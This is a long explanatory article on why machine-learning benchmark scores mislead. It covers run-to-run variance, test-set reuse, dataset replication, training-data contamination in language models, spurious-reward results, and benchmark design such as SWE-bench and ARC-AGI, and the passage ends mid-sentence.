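Training the same algorithm twice produces two different agents, because the starting weights, the exploratory actions and the random events in the game differ. Fixing the random seeds doesn't remove all of this variation, because graphics processors also add some randomness. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated 100 runs with the same seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated.

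Agarwal and colleagues studied random variation in scores on Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. Most papers had reported results from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran each of five algorithms 100 times, then drew small groups of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. The median scores varied a lot from group to group. They also compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. With medians, they needed about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. With the interquartile mean, they needed far fewer.

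Few laboratories can carry out 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting an interval with every score. With five runs per game, a researcher randomly draws five scores from each game's results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. After many thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. On Atari 100k, this method worked well with ten runs per game, but the intervals were too narrow with three.

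These intervals show how much a score might change with new runs on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well, the intervals became much wider. A clear lead on 16 games is therefore weaker evidence about other games than about new runs on the same 16.

This analysis cast doubt on many published comparisons. On Atari 100k, a method called CURL had a higher reported median score than an older one, DER, but CURL's score was the highest of ten evaluations during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way, its score was far higher than CURL's reported one, and their own runs strongly favoured DER. On a set of simulated robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to beat.

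"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" estimated the probability that a run of the supposedly better method beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen Procgen game. A value of 50% means no advantage. For several claimed improvements the probability was only 50–70%, and UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of improving on prioritized level replay. This measure ignores the size of the difference, so a 60% result could still reflect a large gain in a few games.

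### How a test set wears out

CURL's score was too high because it was the best of ten tries. Scores on a test set can become too high in the same way over many years and many papers. Researchers try variants of a model, keep the ones that score well and build on them. No model trains on the test set, but the variants that researchers keep score well partly because they are better and partly by chance.

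Suppose a team tests 20 variants on 400 cases, and each variant has a true accuracy of 80%. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest-scoring variant looks about 3.7 points better than it is. The excess is 2.3 points with 5 variants and 5.0 with 100. A larger test of 10,000 cases reduces the standard error to 0.4 points and the excess for 20 variants to about 0.7 points.

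In practice, the excess is usually smaller. Some variants really are better, so part of a high score's lead is real. Variants also tend to make the same mistakes, so much of the random error in their scores is shared.

The calculation also assumes that the team designs all 20 variants before testing any of them. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts this with adaptive use, in which earlier test results guide the design of later models. Adaptive use can inflate scores much more. If 1,000 sets of answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions are made by flipping coins, the best set will get about 51.6% right. But someone who sees all the scores can reverse the answers in every set that scored below 50% and then answer each question by majority vote. The combined answers will get about 60% right on this test and about 50% on any other. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls the general problem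 adaptive overfitting.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets to see how much of the progress was real (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling procedures as closely as they could.

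| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

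Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, but the ranking hardly changed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The margin of error was only about one point, so chance can't explain drops this large.

Later models' scores fell less on the new test sets than earlier models' scores did. Each extra point on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test set. Adaptive overfitting, which seemed the obvious explanation for the drops, would have produced the opposite pattern. Later models came from more rounds of selection on the original test set, so their scores should have contained more luck and fallen further.

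Recht and colleagues blamed harder images instead. To build the ImageNet test, they had shown each candidate image to at least ten paid workers, who selected the ones that matched a label such as "goldfish". The share of workers who selected an image gives a rough idea of how easy it is to recognize. They made three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy |
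|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers selected the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points between sets of correctly labelled photos from the same source. However, the original images had an average share of 71%, so the matched set should not have been harder.

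*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives a likely reason that the new test images were harder. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how recognizable an image is. The candidate images were harder on average than the original test images, so many of those that scored well enough to match had been lucky. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, an average of 85.2% recognized the original images and 80.7% recognized the matched ones. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained.

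Adaptive overfitting may account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, but the data can't separate its effect from those of other differences between the test sets. Recht and colleagues also concede that reuse might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Testing for that requires new images from exactly the same source as the old ones.

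### Evidence from competitions and deliberate cheating

The competition website Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which determines the scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared scores on the two parts in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

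Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, only one showed a large difference between public and private scores across all submissions, and its organizers confirmed that the public and private parts of the test set were not comparable. Among the top 10% of submissions, which luck was most likely to have helped, the differences were typically under 1 point. Two more competitions stood out in this group, one with a public test set of 90 examples and the other with thousands of brain recordings from only seven people. Most of the larger competitions had more small discrepancies than chance would produce, so some overfitting probably occurred, but it had little practical effect.

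Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned models on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, using eight network designs for each benchmark. In each of 30 repetitions, they tried 30 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, then picked the best one using either a validation set or the test set.

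Using the test set for selection raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language task. In 35 of the 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the normal variation between repetitions. The winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks when every design got this advantage, and only two pairs of adjacent designs swapped places in the rankings. When only one design at a time got it, that design moved up in 18 of the 40 cases.

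Rankings therefore hold despite some misuse of the test set if everyone misuses it equally. However, the experiment used random search, which doesn't learn from earlier scores, so it provides little evidence about adaptive reuse.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

In 2025, researchers argued about Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by public vote. A user sends a question to two anonymous models and picks the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that a few companies could test many private variants and choose which one to make public, and that Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good, the one with the highest score will look about two standard errors better than it is.

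The Arena's operators replied that they publish a score only for the model that a company releases. They also objected that the paper's simulation treated the variants as equally good. They said that when models differ, picking the best of several is a legitimate way to find a better one.

The second point is fair, but it only reduces the problem. The winner of 27 tries is probably both better and luckier than average, and a rival with one try doesn't have that advantage. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the effect of luck, but a company could still learn from 27 rounds of feedback what Arena voters like, which may differ from what its own users like.

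### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a second test set that nobody uses until the end, like the one behind Kaggle's private scores, but it works only once. *Dive into Deep Learning* suggests keeping several test sets and demoting each to a validation set after use, which requires a steady supply of new data. This is easy with games that generate their levels, since a researcher can tune on one set of levels and test on another. The additional evaluations mainly require more computing time.

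In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to reuse one test set safely. Researchers never see the held-out data and can only submit models to a program that has access to it. The program compares each model's scores on the training and held-out data. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The noise makes small improvements hard to detect, and the guarantee of safe reuse covers only a limited number of these noisy answers. The method also requires someone to keep the held-out data secret.

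Designers can still fit a method to the 16 Procgen games themselves. Whiteson and colleagues warned about this kind of overfitting in 2011 and proposed evaluating methods on environments that the designers hadn't tuned them for. The 2020 Procgen competition used a version of this approach, as Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. The organizers wrote four new games, kept them secret, and ran the teams' training code on them as well as on the public games.

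In the final, ten teams' programs trained for 8 million steps on each of the 20 games, once with 200 levels per game and once with unlimited levels. The organizers tested the agents on 1,000 random levels of the game they had trained on. These are some of the average normalized returns:

| Team | Base algorithm | 200 training levels | Unlimited training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | Phasic policy gradient (an extension of PPO) | 0.608 | 0.768 |
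| MSRL | PPO | 0.529 | 0.670 |
| Joao Schapke | P3O | 0.445 | 0.734 |
| Organizers' baseline | PPO | 0.200 | 0.370 |

TRI won both contests, but the other rankings changed a lot. Schapke fell from second with unlimited levels to eighth with 200, while MSRL rose from seventh to second. A method that learns quickly from many levels may not generalize best from a few.

The MSRL team kept the basic PPO algorithm but raised its score from 0.200 to 0.529 by searching carefully for good settings, adjusting the size of the network and penalizing large weights. A new algorithm that beats an untuned PPO baseline may therefore score higher because it was tuned more carefully.

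The competition used the best of three trials as each team's final score, which favours methods with erratic results. TRI's lead of 0.079 with 200 levels is fairly convincing, but the 0.010 gap between second and third place is not. The totals also combine the 4 secret games with the 16 public ones, so they don't show how much performance dropped on the secret games. The secret games were new only to the designers, since each agent trained on the game it was tested on.

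Testing on secret games also takes a lot of computation. Over the whole competition, the organizers evaluated 4,805 submissions, which produced more than 172,000 saved models. Secrecy also becomes less effective as teams receive scores. The four hidden games already made up half of each submission's score in the second round, so a team could use its scores to guide its next attempt without seeing the games.

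## When test questions were in the training data

With language models, researchers can't be sure that a test set was kept out of the training data, as they can with other models even when they reuse the test set often. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, language models learn to predict trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web. Most benchmarks are on the web too, often with their solutions. Developers can search their data for a question but can't read it all. Outside testers usually can't search it, so they have to infer from a model's behaviour whether a test was held out.

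### Questions, answers and near copies

A model trained on a web page that contains a test question and its answer can recall the answer, whereas if the page has only the question, the model may learn the wording but still has to solve the problem. Filters that look for exact matches miss near copies, which are paraphrases, translations or versions of the same problem with different numbers. Near copies are hard to judge because practising on similar problems is a good way to learn. They invalidate a test only when they are so similar to its questions that the model can reuse the answers.

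*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test questions get into training data: the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, fine-tuning data in a similar format, and deliberate inclusion. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the questions, the search results contained both much of the wording and the correct answer. This shows that the material was available, but not that any particular model trained on it.

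### Finishing a question from its first half

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut off the end of each question and recorded how often a model completed the question word for word, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer. One prompt was only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which was about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then correctly answered 7. Llama3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, made up a different question.

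These are the results when the models were given the first 60% of each question. MATH-500 is a set of competition-style problems, and AMC and AIME are American mathematics contests.

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B gives answer | Llama3.1-8B completes question | Llama3.1-8B gives answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
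| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

Mathematical skill can't explain the completions, since a half-finished question could continue in many ways. The 2024 and 2025 AIME contests have the same format, but Qwen2.5 came out before the 2025 contest. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 4 of the 30 answers right whether it saw all of each question or only the first 40%. On AIME 2025, it got 5 right when it saw all of each question and none when it saw only 60%.

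The comparison with Llama's answers is weaker than it looks, because in this setup Llama3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly when given the full text. Its score could hardly fall when part of the text was removed. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions scored 43.6% when given full questions and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each question. Some answers can probably be guessed from part of a question, though Llama may also have been trained on some of the questions.

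A low completion rate doesn't prove that the test questions were absent from a model's training data either. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, but Qwen3-14B, which was trained further for use as an assistant, completed only 7.4%. The later training seems to have made the model less likely to reproduce the questions, but it may not have removed what the model had learned from them.

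### Better scores from random rewards

The leak matters for research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a language model on its own attempts and rewards it when a program confirms the answer. A common algorithm for this is GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and GRPO compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

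Here r̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of its rewards. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If a coin flip decides the rewards, correct and wrong answers both get a value of 0 on average, so the model should learn nothing.

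But Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that coin flips worked surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and improved with every kind of reward they tried:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
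| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the coin flips or the wrong answers, and some got worse.

Wu and colleagues suspected that the training was bringing out memorized answers. To test this, they wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic problems. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into expressions with 1 to 20 steps. Nobody could have published these problems before Qwen2.5 was trained.

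The answers often have many decimal places, so a model would almost never earn an all-or-nothing reward. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct value was b:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct value is 200, an answer of 200.5 scores about 0.75 and one of 210 scores about 0.48.

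They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the small gains on five-step problems faded on ten-step ones. With inverted rewards, performance collapsed.

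This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that the MATH-500 gains came from memorization. The experiment removed the leak, but it also changed the type of problem and the reward formula. A habit that helps with contest problems might be useless for a ten-step calculation with awkward decimals. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would have been a better comparison.

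### Memory, habits or a low starting score

Shao and colleagues think that random rewards strengthen useful habits from pretraining. Their main example is code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and then predicts its output without running it. Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and its accuracy was 60.9% with code and 28.0% without. After training, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half the observed gain.

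They also tested the habit without any training, by making every answer start with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in common benchmark questions, which stored answers can't explain. But when they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, training on wrong answers still raised the MATH-500 score just as much, so code can't explain all of the gain.

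A more mundane explanation is that the starting score was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% when they wrapped each question in the official chat format and 72.2% when they didn't. Training on coin flips brought the model to about 70.8%, roughly what the untrained model scored without the chat format, while training on correct answers brought it to 78.5%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

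Shao and colleagues think random rewards can push the model in a useful direction because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6 before the rule stops it. A token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so the rule never stops it from rising. Random updates could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it favours memorized answers.

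Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that its effect was at least 17 times smaller than the ordinary training signal. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues had found that scores in runs without clipping rose or fell by chance. The role of clipping is therefore unsettled, although Shao and colleagues kept it as their explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026.

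Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. A Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable and the score dropped. They conclude that contamination doesn't explain the effect, but this result doesn't show that, because they also report signs that both the original Llama and its teacher had seen MATH-500.

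Two other results are stronger evidence that memory is not the only cause. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that random or otherwise faulty rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, where it almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo model with random rewards on strings of random tokens instead of questions. This training improved the model's mathematics when the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem, but had a very different effect without the instruction. The strings contain no mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model had already learned.

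### Looking for the memory inside the network

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B after it had trained on faulty rewards. The model had become better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of questions and answers. A Llama model became worse at predicting both.

They traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20 of the network. When they restored part of the original weights in those layers, accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions they classed as stable hardly changed. They also trained a simple classifier to recognize leaked questions from the activity in layer 19. It flagged 79 of 128 supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions, but none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench.

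These experiments locate much of the training effect, but they don't show that it is memorization. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards, which could also happen if the model had learned the answer format, started using Python or got lucky. In the later experiment, the original model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions counted as leaked, so it could already solve most of the questions it had supposedly got wrong.

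They also treated Minerva Math as contaminated because its scores rose a lot, although Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the benchmark's questions. The classifier result is harder to dismiss, but the classifier may partly have learned to recognize the style of MATH-500.

Memory is the best explanation for the exact completions. It may also explain why coin-flip rewards raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, while all the rewards not based on correct answers changed the AIME 2025 score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each test has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. Habits explain why one sentence about Python helped so much, and the low starting score explains why a better prompt could match the coin-flip rewards. All three probably contributed to the gains on MATH-500, but no experiment has yet measured how much each contributed.

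### Rewriting the test

Testers can replace a benchmark's questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math word problems. Their version, GSM1k, has about 1,200 problems, matched to the old ones on features such as the number of steps and how often people solve them correctly. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K also tended to drop more, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

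An easier method is to change the names and numbers in old questions. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of 100 questions to the next. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

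Critics objected to the statistics. A model that gets 80% of such questions right can have a standard error of up to 4 points on a set of 100, so its score could vary from 72% to 88% by chance. Many of the drops were small enough to fit within that range. The templates could also produce larger numbers than those in the original questions, which makes the arithmetic harder even for a model that has never seen GSM8K.

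### Masking an answer option

Another method is to hide one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Someone who knows the subject can find the right answer but has no obvious way to know the exact wording of a wrong one. Reddy M and Karmakar tried this with six models on their 513 MMLU questions. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14.2% of the time and got at least half of its words 45.8% of the time.

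The exact matches suggest that the models had seen some of the questions, but a model can sometimes work out a wrong option from the rest of the question. If a question asks whether two statements are true and lists three of the four combinations, the missing one is obvious. Reddy M and Karmakar also counted a question as memorized if a model could fill in one missing word, which language models learn to do with any text. So their main figure, that 72.5% of the questions show signs of memorization, is much too high to take literally. A set of new questions in the same style would have shown how often the models succeed by guessing.

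One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly, but it had the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as a special kind of distributed memory. A fault in how they extracted the model's answers is a more likely explanation, because in their other experiment DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions right, and guessing among the four options would get about 25%.

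### What a drop in score proves

A test written after a model's training data ends is the simplest protection against leaked questions, as the AIME 2025 results show. But it works only for models older than the test, so testers need a steady supply of new questions. New questions may also be harder or easier than the old ones. Every classifier scored lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test, although none had trained on the old test images.

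A model may therefore score lower on new or altered questions because it hasn't seen them before, because they are harder or less clear, or by chance, and the drop alone doesn't show which. When Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 MMLU questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. But GPT-4o's own accuracy rose from 58.8% to 67.7%, and the loss of memorized wording can't explain a rise.

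Comparing models helps estimate how much of a drop in score comes from harder questions. Suppose one model falls from 90% on an old test to 80% on a new one, while a model known not to have trained on the old test falls from 86% to 80%. Harder questions then probably account for about 6 points of the first model's drop, and only the other 4 need another explanation. This works best when the two models are about equally strong, because harder questions may affect a weak model more.

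A score that doesn't drop isn't proof of a clean test either. For example, Djiré and colleagues' rewording test seems to have missed a benchmark that StarCoder had trained on.

### Remembered fixes in SWE-bench Verified

Contamination also affects tests of agents, which work through many steps instead of giving one answer. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. An agent receives a description of a real bug and the project's code from before the repair. It can read files, run programs and edit the code, and hidden tests then check its solution. The original repair is public and part of every later version of the project, so a model may well have trained on it.

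*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench problems by withholding the code. Given only the description of the bug, models named the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, but at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. This gap may exist because the models knew how popular projects are organized, even if they didn't remember the particular repair. In a second test, the models had to write out the function involved, and up to 35% of five-token sequences matched the original, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks. This is more direct evidence that they remembered the code.

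In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were too hard or faulty. It examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that rejected working solutions.

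Contamination distorts scores more when tests are faulty. Suppose a hidden test requires a function to have a specific name that isn't in the bug description. An agent that remembers the original fix will pass, but one that solves the problem from scratch will probably fail. As scores approach the maximum achievable on the fair tasks alone, further gains may increasingly come from memory.

The tests can also be too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program searched for wrong solutions that would still pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried. Agents don't necessarily submit such solutions, but a pass is weaker evidence of a correct repair than it seems.

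SWE-Bench Pro includes tasks from companies' private code, which web crawlers can't reach, to try to keep them out of training data. Its developer, Scale AI, reported in 2025 that GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks but only about 15% of the private ones. GPT-5 may have remembered some of the public tasks, but the private projects may also be harder or less conventional. Keeping code private also doesn't make the tests accurate. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark less than five months earlier.

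*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the results of checks for leaks and faulty tasks, any unstated requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful for buyers and researchers. If two agents are 5 points apart on the full benchmark but level on the clean tasks, the lead may come from memorized fixes or faulty tests.

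## Testing agents on games they have never seen

If every test question were new to both the model and its developers, nobody would need to search for leaks. François Chollet, then at Google, argued for such tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). His main concern was that developers can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or hand-written rules, so that skill is weak evidence of how well the system would handle other tasks.

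One of his examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat the world champions. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

Chollet distinguishes three degrees of generalization:

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
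|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases of a known task | A classifier that recognizes cats in new photos |
| Broad | Situations its developers didn't foresee, within a wide class of tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new kinds of task | People |

Held-out Procgen levels test local generalization. They are new to the agent, but its developers know the game and can tune the agent for it. The secret games in the 2020 Procgen competition were new to the developers, but the agents trained on them. Chollet wanted tasks that were new to both the agent and its developers, and a measure of how efficiently a system learns them.

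His formula for intelligence comes from algorithmic information theory, in which the complexity of a solution is the length of the shortest program for it. Without the weights for different tasks and different courses of training, it looks like this:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

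- **Generalization difficulty** is the share of the full solution that a system can't get from the best solution to the training cases. It is zero if the training solution already works on the test.
- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system has before it starts learning, for example because a developer built it in.
- **Experience** is the amount of new, relevant information the system receives while it learns.

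Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 at a game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs less experience than the second, 0.1 compared with 0.5, the first scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.1) = 3 and the second scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1.

These numbers are invented, and real ones aren't available, because no algorithm can find the shortest program in general. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder that a fair test has to control for priors and experience.

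### How the grid puzzles fell

Chollet's paper came with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule, such as filling in every closed shape, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering one answer doesn't help with the next. To keep priors roughly equal, Chollet designed the puzzles to rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and basic geometry.

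According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best program scored 20% in 2020, and the record was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in that time. Two methods of adapting to each puzzle then raised scores quickly. Test-time training briefly updates a model's weights on the puzzle's examples, and the best entry in the 2024 competition reached 55.5%. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024.

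The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, in March 2025. The average person scored 60% on it, and the released version of o3 scored about 3% (*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*). The winning score in the annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) to 91.25% in 2026. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%.

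The puzzles used for scoring stayed secret throughout, but a developer can still train a model on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the technical report for the next benchmark, describes how. The developer has a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of puzzles, a secret one is likely to resemble something from training.

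The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. It cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the foundation's prompt contained the numbers without mentioning ARC or the colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, which is the correct ARC code. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show that anyone generated puzzles by the million, because the public puzzles and people's code for displaying them use the same colours.

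### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. On each turn, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by experiment. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

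The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. To check for similarity, they looked for a single program that could solve two of the games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, which would mean the games were probably too similar. They also ran up to a million steps of random play to make sure it wouldn't beat any level after the first.

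The benchmark has 25 public games, which serve only as a demonstration. The foundation uses another 55 semi-private games to test commercial models through the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are fully private and are used to score the annual Kaggle competition, where programs run without internet access. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately share few rules with them. The foundation never puts public-game scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little one can conclude from those scores, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

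Ten members of the public tried each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3 at a test centre in San Francisco, with no instructions and a soft limit of 20 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten finished every level. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, which means that some people solved each game, although a typical person doesn't solve them all.

### Counting actions

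The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as how many levels it finishes. Time spent thinking is free. For each level l, the foundation compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

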